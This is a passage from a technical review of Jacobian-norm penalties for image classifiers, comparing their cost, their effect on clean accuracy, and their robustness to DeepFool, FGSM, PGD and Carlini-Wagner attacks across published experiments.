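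To reproduce a result, it is safer to start from the published λ and adjust it until the Jacobian norm, computed exactly on test images with the same preprocessing, matches the reported value.

### Accuracy and Jacobian norm

Varga and colleagues trained a ReLU version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on 2,000 MNIST images. They trained it ten times with each version of the penalty, using a new random training set each time, and chose λ using 10,000 held-out images.

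| Penalty | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Projected, on logits | 97.79% | 0.12 |
| Exact, on logits | 97.76% | 0.13 |
| Exact, on probabilities | 97.63% | 0.15 |

The projected penalty's lead over the exact penalty on logits is three test images out of 10,000. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between the projected penalty and the exact penalty on probabilities, which differ in both the estimator and the output used.

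If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the projected penalty's advantage over the exact penalty on logits is about −0.09 to 0.15 percentage points. The exact penalty raised the network's score by 0.37 points, from 97.39% without a penalty. At the low end of the interval, the projection would have lost about a quarter of that gain.

Hoffman and colleagues compared one projection, three projections and the exact penalty on MNIST, using a LeNet variant with tanh units, λ = 0.01 and batches of 100. They ran each version five times and tracked test accuracy and the Jacobian norm on test images throughout training. They call the differences in both measures negligible, but show them only as curves. The norm is the more informative measure because a noisy penalty could leave accuracy unchanged without shrinking the Jacobian.

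Long training helps explain these results. The stated batch sizes and step counts imply that both experiments went through the training images about 250 times, so the penalty for each image was estimated with about 250 different projections. If the weights stayed fixed, averaging over these projections would reduce the worst-case error for one image from over 120% to under 10%. The weights change during training, especially early on, but averaging over the images in each batch reduces the noise further.

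Neither paper compared the two versions under attack, and similar Jacobian norms make similar robustness likely but not certain.

### What ten classes can show about a thousand

The support for using one projection with a thousand classes comes mainly from the variance formulas, which give a spherical projection only a slightly higher worst-case error with a thousand classes than with ten. But those formulas don't bound the relative noise in the gradient with respect to the weights, and the MNIST experiments can't show how that noise changes with more classes because MNIST has only ten.

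Hoffman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with the projected penalty, using batches of 256, 100 passes through the data and one run for each of three positive values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.001. This shows that the method is practical at that size, but they had no exact run for comparison. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* also used a single projection for its Frobenius penalty on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, without an exact version. If the penalty does poorly on such datasets, we can't tell from these experiments whether the cause is the projection noise or the penalty itself.

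Comparing one projection with ten would take less compute. If the extra projections changed neither the Jacobian norm nor the robust accuracy, noise would be unlikely to explain a poor result. The experiment in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that favored a single projection compared it only with two and four projections, again on MNIST.

### Running time

Hoffman and colleagues timed training with the projected penalty on a single GPU, and Sokolić and colleagues timed training with the exact and layer-wise penalties on older hardware and software. The times below are multiples of each network's training time without a penalty.

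| Penalty | Network and dataset | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | LeNet variant, MNIST | about 1.3 |
| Projected | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | about 2 |
| Exact, on probabilities | Convolutional network, MNIST | 10 |
| Layer-wise | Residual network, ImageNet | 1.58 |

The factor of 10 comes from 0.003 and 0.030 seconds per batch, so with rounding it could be anywhere from about 8 to 12.

A rough count of multiplications gives similar figures. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes three, because carrying gradients back through the layers and computing the weight gradients take one unit each. Each projection adds about three more, one to carry the gradient back to the pixels and two to differentiate that calculation. Training with n projections should therefore take about 1 + n times as long as ordinary training, which is 2 times for the projected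 penalty with one projection, 11 times for the exact penalty with ten classes, and 1,001 times with a thousand classes. The ratio for the small MNIST network probably stays below 2 because fixed overheads take up much of each step.

MNIST has ten classes, so the projection can reduce the number of extra backward passes at most tenfold, although Hoffman and colleagues say that it reduces computation by orders of magnitude in their comparison. A saving of several orders of magnitude would require hundreds or thousands of classes.

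Better algorithms for the exact penalty help less than random projection. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) reduces the number of calculations by roughly a third for ReLU and similar activation functions, but the number still grows in proportion to C.

Hoffman and colleagues also derive a closed-form gradient of the exact penalty for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers. For each layer, the formula multiplies layer Jacobians along a path that runs from that layer back to the input, forward through the whole network, and back from the output to the layer. This removes the randomness of projection. They describe the formula as computationally efficient but give no timings. When layers are much wider than the number of classes C, even the most efficient order of multiplication takes a number of operations proportional to C, so the formula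 is most attractive for small networks with few classes.

Applying a penalty only occasionally also saves time. In the *Matrix-Free* paper's CIFAR-100 experiments, applying a penalty once every 50 steps improved accuracy by up to one point and added negligible time. That penalty used the two-to-infinity norm, so the result may not hold for the Frobenius norm. By the count above, one Frobenius projection every 50 steps would add about 2% to the training time. It would also make the penalty 50 times weaker on average, unless a larger λ compensated.

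### Memory

Each recorded backward pass takes up memory until the final differentiation, but Hoffman and colleagues report only running times, not memory use. The exact option in Facebook's code sums the contributions of all C classes before differentiating, so it holds C recorded passes in memory at once. Differentiating each class's contribution separately and summing the weight gradients would keep memory use from growing with C.

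Memory can become the tighter limit for large inputs. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026) fine-tuned a weather-forecasting network with 74.7 million parameters on a 720-by-1,440 grid. It used a different penalty, which takes four Jacobian products per call. With a batch of two on an 80-gigabyte GPU, differentiating the whole network would have exceeded the available memory even at low precision, so the penalty covered only the later blocks.

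The penalty can be estimated without recording a backward pass by adding small noise to the input and measuring the change in the output. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) takes this approach, with one draw of Gaussian noise per training step. The noise level has to be chosen with some care, because with large noise the network's curvature affects the estimate, and with very small noise the change in the output can be lost to rounding error.

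### ReLU units that switch

Gradient descent normally relies on a continuous loss, but in a ReLU network the penalty jumps when a unit switches on or off. The penalty also gives the biases no gradient.

If f(x) = ReLU(x + b) and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the squared derivative at x is 1 when x is above −b and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all x, the penalty is (1 + b)/2, a smooth function that falls by 0.05 when b falls by 0.1. But backpropagation gives a gradient of zero for b at every x, because it leaves out the effect of b on whether the ReLU is active. Averaging over many images therefore smooths the jumps in the penalty but doesn't restore the missing part of the gradient.

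Etmann concludes that optimizing over batches makes instability from the jumps less of a concern. Varga and colleagues saw no optimization problems that they could attribute to the jumps, and speculate that a single update switches few units on or off for any given image. Despite the missing gradient, the penalty still reduces the weights that contribute to the Jacobian through active units, and the cross-entropy continues to train the biases. In a ReLU network that Hoffman and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the projected penalty lowered the average Jacobian norm from 115.1 to 4.0.

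The exact penalty has the same jumps and missing gradient, so the projection doesn't cause them. The two MNIST comparisons also agree, even though Varga and colleagues used ReLU units and Hoffman and colleagues used tanh, which doesn't produce jumps.

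## Experiments on clean accuracy

The Jacobian penalty usually raises clean accuracy when training images are scarce, sometimes by several percentage points. With a full training set, it has mostly raised or lowered accuracy by less than two points. The gains are largest for networks trained without data augmentation (randomly shifting, flipping or cropping the training images).

### Small training sets

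Varga and colleagues made small versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by drawing 200 training images per class at random. They trained ten networks per condition, each on a new draw, without data augmentation. They tuned the baseline's settings first, then added the projected penalty and tuned only λ. The table gives mean test accuracy without and with the penalty.

| Small dataset | No weight decay | With weight decay |
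|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.25% → 97.69% | 97.40% → 97.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.27% → 50.41% | 55.63% → 59.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.81% → 41.80% | 49.56% → 52.49% |

With weight decay, the gain on CIFAR-10 is 3.6 points. If the runs were independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 1.9 to 5.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The size of the gain on CIFAR-100 is less certain because the baseline with weight decay had a standard deviation of 2.96 points between runs, against 0.65 with the penalty. A few baseline runs may have trained badly.

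On both CIFAR datasets, weight decay alone added about three times as much accuracy as the Jacobian penalty alone. But adding the penalty to weight decay still improved accuracy, so the two aren't interchangeable, as they would be in a linear model.

The largest gain was on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images per class. Accuracy there rose from 44.62% to 50.76%. This is some evidence that a single random projection still works with many classes, although Varga and colleagues did not train with the exact penalty for comparison.

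The confidence penalty is a much simpler regularizer that discourages the network from putting nearly all the probability on one class and needs no derivatives with respect to the pixels. On small CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 55.63% to 58.30%, about three quarters of the projected penalty's gain, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. On small CIFAR-100 the projected penalty had a clearer lead, with 52.49% against the confidence penalty's 51.04%.

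Varga and colleagues chose λ using 10,000 held-out labeled images, five times as many as they trained on for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Anyone with that many labels would train on them, so in practice λ would have to be chosen on a much smaller validation set. This may not matter much, since they found that a wide range of values improved accuracy on small CIFAR-10. They also point out that the projected penalty doesn't use labels, so it could be applied to unlabeled images, but they didn't test this.

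Hoffman and colleagues used even smaller training sets, with as few as one image per class. They ran each condition 15 times on the small sets and five times on the full ones, with λ = 0.01 throughout. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Training images per class | No regularizer | Weight decay | Dropout | Jacobian penalty | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
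| MNIST, 3 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| MNIST, 10 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| MNIST, 30 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| MNIST, all | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 17.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
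| CIFAR-10, all | 76.8 | 77.8 | 80.7 | 75.4 | 78.6 |

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that none of the three regularizers changes MNIST accuracy significantly. Their confidence intervals suggest a small exception at 30 images per class, where the penalty's gain of 0.9 points exceeds its uncertainty of about 0.6 points.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy by 2.0 points with one training image per class and by 3.4 points with 30, though even then the network classified only 30% of test images correctly. With 10 and 30 images per class, dropout did slightly better than the penalty, and combining the two with weight decay did best, beating dropout alone by about two points. Weight decay alone made no difference at those two sizes, so the penalty is probably responsible for most of that gain.

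### The experiments of Sokolić and colleagues

Sokolić and colleagues used two penalties, both on the softmax probabilities. For fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks, they computed the exact penalty. For residual networks, they used a layer-wise penalty. They picked one class at random for each image and, at every layer, penalized the squared gradient of that class's probability with respect to the layer's input. Each layer's term adjusted only that layer's weights. Gu and Rigazio's layer-wise penalty measures how each layer affects the next one rather than the final output.

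| Network and dataset | Penalty | Small training set | Medium training set | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | Exact | 1,000 images: 94.00% → 96.03% | 5,000: 97.59% → 98.20% | 50,000: 99.10% → 99.35% |
| Convolutional, LaRED | Exact | 2,000: 61.40% → 63.56% | 10,000: 87.01% → 88.24% | 50,000: 97.18% → 97.54% |
| Batch-normalized, CIFAR-10 | Exact | 2,500: 60.86% → 66.15% | 10,000: 76.35% → 80.57% | 50,000: 87.44% → 88.95% |
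| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | Layer-wise | 2,500: 55.69% → 62.79% | 10,000: 71.79% → 78.70% | 50,000, augmented: 93.34% → 94.32% |

LaRED consists of depth-camera images of 81 hand gestures. The table's figures are for new images of the people in the training set. For people who were not in the training set, accuracy with 50,000 training images was much lower, and the penalty raised it from 45.12% to 46.78%.

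Sokolić and colleagues say that the penalty helps most when training data are limited. The gain in percentage points was larger with less data, which agrees with their bound on test error, but this is mainly because there were more errors to remove. The share of errors removed did not consistently fall as the training set grew. It went from 34% with 1,000 images to 28% with 50,000 on MNIST, and from 14% with 2,500 images to 12% with 50,000 for the batch-normalized network. On LaRED it rose from 6% to 13%.

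The baselines make these results harder to interpret. The MNIST and LaRED experiments compare the penalty with weight decay, so they don't show how much the penalty would help when combined with weight decay. Sokolić and colleagues list no weight decay for their batch-normalized network, and they argue that standard weight decay can't be applied to such networks. But weight decay raised the accuracy of Varga and colleagues' batch-normalized residual network on small CIFAR-10 by 7.4 points. It might therefore have provided some of the 5.3 points that the penalty added to Sokolić and colleagues' network with 2,500 images.

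Sokolić and colleagues also compared the exact penalty with weight decay in fully connected networks of two to four layers, and the penalty gave higher accuracy in every case. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained with the penalty on 20,000 images was about as accurate as one trained with weight decay on 50,000.

Their ImageNet experiment compared 18-layer residual networks trained on reduced images with and without the layer-wise penalty, and it shows how much the benefit depends on augmentation.

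| ImageNet training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.82% | 28.29% |
| With penalty | 59.52% | 35.69% |
| With augmentation | 59.89% | 46.75% |
| With augmentation and penalty | 59.54% | 47.51% |

Both the penalty and augmentation prevented the network from memorizing its training images, as the fall in training accuracy from 90% to 60% shows. But augmentation alone raised test accuracy by 18.5 points, while the penalty alone raised it by 7.4. Adding the penalty to augmentation gained only 0.8 points more.

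### Full training sets

The logit penalty has done less well on full training sets. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiments, it barely changed MNIST accuracy (99.0% against 98.9% without it) but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%, a loss well outside the confidence intervals. Dropout alone reached 80.7% on CIFAR-10, while dropout, weight decay and the penalty together reached only 78.6%. Weight decay alone raised accuracy by a point, so the penalty is the more likely cause of the drop.

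The CIFAR-10 results also show that a network can be accurate on clean images without a small Jacobian. The dropout network was the most accurate and had the largest average Jacobian norm, 184.2, compared with 115.1 for the unregularized network.

One likely reason for the loss in accuracy is that λ was too large. Hoffman and colleagues chose its value on MNIST, for both clean accuracy and robustness to noise, and reused it on CIFAR-10 without tuning. Because CIFAR-10 pixels are scaled differently, the same λ regularizes more strongly there.

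Jakubovitz and Giryes found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed little over a wide range of λ. It was 88.79% without the penalty, stayed between 88.65% and 89.16% for every λ up to 0.5, and fell to 81.46% at λ = 5. They chose λ = 0.5, which gave 89.16%. They mention no validation set, and no other λ in the sweep gave a higher test accuracy, so the gain of 0.37 points could partly come from selecting λ by test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 59.64% to 59.20%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.08% to 98.44% at their chosen λ of 0.1 and to 95.24% at λ = 1. They accepted the loss at λ = 0.1 in return for a larger fooling distance.

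Varga and colleagues tested the projected penalty and the loss-gradient penalty on the full CIFAR-10 training set with augmentation. They trained one residual network for each λ.

| λ | Projected penalty | Loss-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.71% | 93.71% |
| 0.0001 | 93.74% | 93.98% |
| 0.0003 | 93.66% | 94.08% |
| 0.001 | 93.55% | 93.94% |
| 0.003 | 93.54% | 94.04% |
| 0.01 | 93.01% | 94.14% |
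| 0.03 | 92.49% | 93.80% |
| 0.1 | 93.14% | 93.46% |

The projected penalty's best result is three test images better than the baseline, which is effectively no improvement. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points at λ = 0.03 but by only 0.6 at λ = 0.1. A stronger penalty is unlikely to be less harmful, so differences of about half a point may be variation between runs. Both columns also depend on the same single baseline run. If that run's accuracy was unusually low by chance, all the loss-gradient results look better than they should, and the projected penalty's losses look too small.

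This network used batch normalization, which may have weakened the penalty if the runs used the code printed in the 2017 paper. That code shares one random vector across images, while the code in the 2018 journal version draws a separate vector for each image.

The two columns may differ because the logit penalty, unlike the loss-gradient penalty, doesn't fade as the network fits its training images, so it competes with the cross-entropy throughout training. The penalty on probabilities fades like the loss-gradient penalty, and Sokolić and colleagues found gains with it even on full training sets. Jakubovitz and Giryes's results fit this explanation on MNIST and CIFAR-100, where the loss-gradient penalty gave 99.25% and 62.55%, well above the Jacobian penalty. But on CIFAR-10 the Jacobian penalty did better, with 89.16% against 88.56% for the loss-gradient penalty. The projected logit penalty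 also did better than the loss-gradient penalty on the small CIFAR datasets, and the loss-gradient penalty lowered accuracy on small CIFAR-100 from 49.56% to 48.72%.

A more recent experiment also found almost no effect with full data. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* reports 75.5% accuracy on augmented CIFAR-100 without a penalty and 75.7% with the projected Frobenius penalty, averaged over three runs. The reported variation was 0.2 and 0.5 points respectively, so the difference is within the noise. Penalties on the spectral and infinity norms gave 75.7% and 75.8%.

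### Penalizing from the start or afterwards

Jakubovitz and Giryes recommend training the network normally first and adding the penalty only in a second phase. On MNIST, they compared this with applying the penalty from the start, for their own penalty and two others. The undefended network's accuracy was 99.08%.

| Penalty | From the start | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 98.35% | 98.44% |
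| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.64% | 98.91% |
| Loss gradient | 99.25% | 99.44% |

They explain that the first phase trains the network purely for accuracy, so the second makes only a small change to a solution that is already good, whereas a penalty applied from the start affects the whole course of training. The two-phase method was also slightly more robust to DeepFool. Its average fooling distance, as a fraction of the image's length, was 0.342, compared with 0.329 with the penalty from the start and 0.207 for the undefended network.

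For the Jacobian penalty, the difference in accuracy is nine images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. All three penalties did better in the second phase, which makes the result a little more convincing, and Jakubovitz and Giryes say they found the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But a second phase also means more training, and they don't report results for a network that continued ordinary training for the same time. That control would be especially useful for the loss-gradient penalty, whose two-phase accuracy was higher than the undefended network's.

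The order of training also affects their main comparison of defenses on MNIST, which uses the two-phase result for the Jacobian penalty but the from-the-start results for the other two defenses. With two-phase results for all three, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty's lead in clean accuracy over the Jacobian penalty would be 0.47 points instead of 0.20.

Even if the two orders give equal accuracy, the two-phase method has a practical advantage. It can be applied to an already trained network, and only the second phase requires the extra computation.

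### Tuned penalties and weak baselines

Tuning λ for clean accuracy makes a loss of accuracy unlikely, because the candidate values usually include some that are too small to do much. The smallest value in Varga and colleagues' search, 0.0001, had almost no effect on the full CIFAR-10 set. Such experiments therefore measure the largest gain the penalty can give, whereas experiments that choose λ for robustness, or reuse a value from another dataset, can also show a loss. This difference explains some of the disagreement between the papers.

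Many of the baselines are also weak by current standards. The best image classifiers now exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, while the unpenalized networks in these experiments reached between 76.8% and 93.7% on the full training set. On Tiny ImageNet, Varga and colleagues' penalized network reached 50.76% without augmentation, while the *Matrix-Free* baseline, a different network trained with augmentation, reached 57.8% with no Jacobian penalty. The penalty's six-point gain on that dataset may therefore be mostly a substitute for augmentation. However, augmentation, unlike the penalty, requires knowing which changes leave the correct label intact, which is easy for photographs but can be much harder for other kinds of data.

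The architectures are mostly old as well. The 2025 *Matrix-Free* experiments used a wide residual network, a 2016 design, and Martnishn's 2026 runs with a layer-wise penalty used small fully connected networks. None of these experiments included a transformer, the architecture used in many current image classifiers, so they don't show whether the penalty would raise or lower a transformer's clean accuracy.

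## Attack experiments with the penalty alone

The Jacobian penalty alone can make a network harder to fool, but the gain varies a lot between experiments. In 2018, Jakubovitz and Giryes found that attacks needed perturbations 1.7 to 2.8 times as long, and in 2019, Hoffman and colleagues found that they typically needed perturbations twice as long. Both found little loss of clean accuracy. In the 2025 experiments of *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, which used larger networks and mostly harder datasets, the penalty gave almost no protection even against very small perturbations.

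### DeepFool distances

Jakubovitz and Giryes attacked small convolutional networks with DeepFool. They divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of its image and averaged these ratios. A ratio of 0.03 means the root-mean-square change per pixel is 3% of the image's root-mean-square pixel value.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.207 | 0.0121 | 0.0061 |
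| Adversarial training | 0.224 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.234 | 0.0143 | 0.0076 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.290 | 0.0208 | not run |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.342 | 0.0342 | 0.0155 |

The Jacobian penalty gave the longest distance on all three datasets. The CIFAR-100 comparison excludes Cross-Lipschitz regularization because that method took unreasonably long with 100 classes.

Even with the penalty, the CIFAR-10 network was easy to fool. The perturbation norm needed to fool it, relative to the image norm, was only a sixth of that needed for the undefended MNIST network.

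These ratios can't be converted into robust accuracy at a standard perturbation size such as 8/255, because Jakubovitz and Giryes don't state how they scaled the pixels, and an average doesn't show how distances vary between images. A mean of 0.034 could come from a distance of 0.034 for every image, or from 0.068 for half of them and nearly zero for the rest.

DeepFool may also overstate the gain because it treats the network as linear at each step. Suppose the logit gap is 1 and falls by 1 per unit of distance for the first 0.2 units, then by 3 per unit. The boundary is 0.47 units away, but DeepFool takes a step of length 1 and stops because the class has changed.

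This error could be larger for the penalized network, because on MNIST the Jacobian norm rose by a larger proportion from the original to the altered images with the penalty than without it.

### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Jakubovitz and Giryes also varied λ. The table gives clean accuracy and the relative DeepFool distance for most of the values they tried.

| λ | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
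|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| 0.005 | 98.96% | 0.240 | 88.65% | 0.0174 |
| 0.01 | 98.97% | 0.263 | 88.76% | 0.0180 |
| 0.05 | 98.62% | 0.324 | 88.73% | 0.0244 |
| 0.1 | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0269 |
| 0.5 | 96.92% | 0.335 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| 1 | 95.24% | 0.335 | 87.82% | 0.0408 |
| 2 | – | – | 86.30% | 0.0483 |
| 5 | – | – | 81.46% | 0.0460 |

On MNIST, the distance stopped growing at λ = 0.1, and stronger penalties only reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it kept growing up to λ = 2, where the perturbations were four times as long as without the penalty and clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

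At λ = 0.1 on MNIST, the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian fell by a factor of 4.4, but the measured fooling distance rose only 1.7-fold. If the logit gaps had stayed the same, the bound on that distance would have risen by about a factor of 4.4. A likely reason for the smaller rise is that the network lowered the penalty partly by shrinking its logits.

The sweep also allows a fairer comparison with the other penalties. The main table tests each defense at only one strength, so a defense can look better just because it gives up more accuracy. On MNIST, the two-phase loss-gradient penalty reached a distance of 0.240 with a clean accuracy of 99.44%. The Jacobian penalty reached the same distance at λ = 0.005, but with a clean accuracy of 98.96%.

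Two-phase Cross-Lipschitz regularization reached a distance of 0.300 with an accuracy of 98.91%. The Jacobian penalty had shorter distances at similar accuracies (0.263 at 98.97% and, with λ = 0.02, 0.289 at 98.76%). So part of the Jacobian penalty's lead on MNIST came from settings with lower accuracy. The accuracy differences amount to a few dozen test images at most, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs.

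The Jacobian penalty had a clearer advantage over Cross-Lipschitz regularization on CIFAR-10. At λ = 0.1, it had higher accuracy (89.16% against 88.91%) and a longer distance (0.0269 against 0.0208).

### How long the distance could become

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* contains a theorem about the largest possible fooling distance of a locally linear classifier. The argument is simplest for a ReLU network without biases, whose logits at an image x are exactly Jx. For the correct class a and another class b, the first-order fooling distance divided by the length of the image is

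(J_a − J_b) · x / (‖J_a − J_b‖ ‖x‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the image and J_a − J_b, so it can't exceed 1. It equals 1 when J_a − J_b points in the same direction as the image, and the shortest successful perturbation then erases the image completely. For networks with biases, the theorem limits how much they can add to the distance. Under that limit, the most robust classifier is again one whose Jacobian rows are all multiples of the image.

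The ratio of 0.034 on CIFAR-10 is far below 1, but real classifiers can't come close to 1 for most images. An image of another class is often nearer than the all-zero image, and the decision boundary has to pass between that image and the original.

The theorem doesn't show that training with the penalty produces such a classifier. The paper's attack results on tabular data don't test this either, because they compare two kinds of kernel machine trained without the penalty.

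### Penalizing an earlier layer

Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalizing the Jacobian of a hidden layer in their MNIST classifier, much as contractive autoencoders do.

The relative DeepFool distance was 0.342 with the penalty on the logits, 0.282 with it on the last hidden layer (1,024 units), and 0.232 with it one layer further back (3,136 units). The last figure is not much above the undefended network's 0.207. The suggested explanation is that the later layers, which the penalty doesn't cover, can compensate by amplifying the features again.

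They also tried to block this compensation by fixing the weights of the later layers to perpendicular columns of length 1. The distance was then 0.296 for the last hidden layer and 0.225 for the one before it. This helped in the first case but not in the second, where it also made the undefended network easier to fool, with a distance of 0.176.

Penalizing hidden layers also takes far more computation, since the Jacobian has a row for every unit in the layer. Penalizing the last hidden layer required reducing the batch size from 500 to 50.

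### FGSM and changes to a few pixels

Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured accuracy under FGSM at a range of perturbation sizes ε on all three datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy than the loss-gradient penalty, Cross-Lipschitz regularization or adversarial training. They published these results only as curves. FGSM takes a single step, so it often misses perturbations that an iterative attack of the same size would find. Jakubovitz and Giryes discussed PGD, an iterative attack, as earlier work but didn't test their networks against it.

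The third attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes only a few pixels. It uses J to find the pixel whose change would most favor a chosen wrong class, changes that pixel, and repeats. It ran for 80 steps on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the Jacobian penalty did better than the other defenses, but on MNIST it did worse than the loss-gradient penalty.

They attribute the loss on MNIST to a mismatch of norms. Changing n pixels by an amount A each gives a perturbation of L2 length √n·|A|, so changing one pixel by 1 has the same L2 length as changing 100 pixels by 0.1. The Jacobian penalty is meant to increase the L2 distance to the decision boundary, while this attack is measured only by the number of pixels changed.

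The mismatch is real, but it doesn't explain the result, because the loss-gradient penalty also sums squared derivatives over the pixels and still performed best on MNIST. It also doesn't explain why the Jacobian penalty should do better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

In another MNIST experiment, penalizing the last hidden layer protected better against this attack than penalizing the logits, but worse against FGSM and DeepFool. Evidently, a longer L2 fooling distance doesn't guarantee more robustness to changes in a few pixels.

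### PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks

Hoffman and colleagues used stronger attacks. They tested a LeNet variant on MNIST, a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. All the networks used weight decay, and all except ResNet-18 used dropout. The results therefore show what the penalty adds to ordinary regularization.

Their PGD attack took steps of 1/255 until the prediction changed. It could change each pixel by at most 32/255 on MNIST or 16/255 on the other two datasets. For both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, they recorded the L2 distance at which the attack succeeded, usually on 1,000 test images, and plotted accuracy against distance.

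With λ = 0.01, the penalty made the MNIST network more robust to both attacks. It also improved robustness to the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. This is better evidence than the DeepFool results because the Carlini-Wagner attack explicitly searches for a short perturbation, while DeepFool stops as soon as a linear step changes the class.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the networks at the shortest L2 distances, followed by PGD, FGSM and random noise. FGSM and PGD are inefficient when distance is measured in L2, because each step moves every pixel by the same amount, however little that pixel matters. Hoffman and colleagues warn that distances from these two attacks can be misleading about where the nearest decision boundary lies.

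The Carlini-Wagner results for ResNet-18 are less reliable. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack failed to fool the network on some images beyond a certain distance, and Hoffman and colleagues hadn't tuned the attack's settings to fix this. Since larger perturbations should make an attack easier, these failures suggest that the search got stuck, not that the network was robust.

They encountered gradient masking in another defense, defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a large number called the temperature. Their network trained at a temperature of 100 looked robust to FGSM and PGD attacks at the usual temperature of 1, but was fragile when they attacked it at 100. This masking comes from very large logits, which the Jacobian penalty discourages.

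### Doubling the fooling distance

Hoffman and colleagues repeated the attacks with different values of λ. Larger values generally made the networks more robust but reduced clean accuracy by varying amounts. They conclude that one can typically double the fooling distance without losing much accuracy, and that practitioners can choose λ to get the balance of robustness and accuracy they need.

They give no table of distances and accuracies to support this, only curves for each network, averaged over five runs. But the DeepFool results of Jakubovitz and Giryes are roughly consistent with it. On CIFAR-10, the distance doubled at λ = 0.05 with no real change in accuracy. On MNIST, it didn't quite double at any λ, and accuracy fell by 0.64 points at the λ that gave the longest distance.

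Doubling is a larger gain than Gu and Rigazio reported for the layer-wise penalty on MNIST, where the perturbations had to be 8% to 27% larger. They used a different attack and different networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Hoffman and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for each λ. The penalty improved robustness to both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but they call these results preliminary. The experiment shows that the penalty can have a visible effect with a thousand classes, but the size of the effect is uncertain because they ran each setting only once and did not tune the attack.

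### The comparison with adversarial training

Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty alone did better than adversarial training on MNIST, under both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. But their adversarial training was very mild. It altered each training image with a single FGSM step of random size between 0 and 0.01.

The largest of these training perturbations was about 2.6/255, and the average was half that. The PGD attack on MNIST could change each pixel by up to 32/255, more than 12 times the largest training perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the attack's limit was more than six times the largest training perturbation.

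The training perturbations were also small by the standards of other work. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) tests its networks with 40 steps of PGD at a size of 0.3 on MNIST and seven steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, settings it shares with many other papers on defenses. The largest training perturbation of Hoffman and colleagues was a thirtieth of the first size and about a third of the second. (The 2022 paper combines a layer-wise Jacobian penalty with a penalty on the loss gradient, so its own results don't measure the Jacobian penalty alone.)

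Tuning may have favored the penalty as well. Hoffman and colleagues tuned λ on MNIST but report no search over the size of the training perturbations. A single-step attack is also a poor substitute for PGD during training.

The experiment shows that a moderately strong penalty protects an MNIST network better than single-step adversarial training with perturbations of at most 0.01. It can't show that the penalty beats adversarial training as people normally use it, with several attack steps and perturbations of the size they want to defend against. Later work has repeated the claim without this qualification. For example, Wu and Li cite the paper as showing that Jacobian regularization outperforms an adversarial training defense.

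The adversarial training in Jakubovitz and Giryes's experiments was weak too. On MNIST, they altered images with DeepFool and varied the share of altered images in each batch. The relative distance was 0.237 with 10% altered images but fell to 0.187 with 50%, which is worse than with no defense. DeepFool stops as soon as the class changes, so its images usually lie only slightly beyond the decision boundary. Training on them doesn't require the network to resist larger changes.

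The main table gives 0.224 for adversarial training, reportedly with the best share of altered images, but the sweep reached 0.237. The Jacobian penalty's 0.342 is well above both figures, although adversarial training was a weak competitor here.

### PGD results with 1,000 training images

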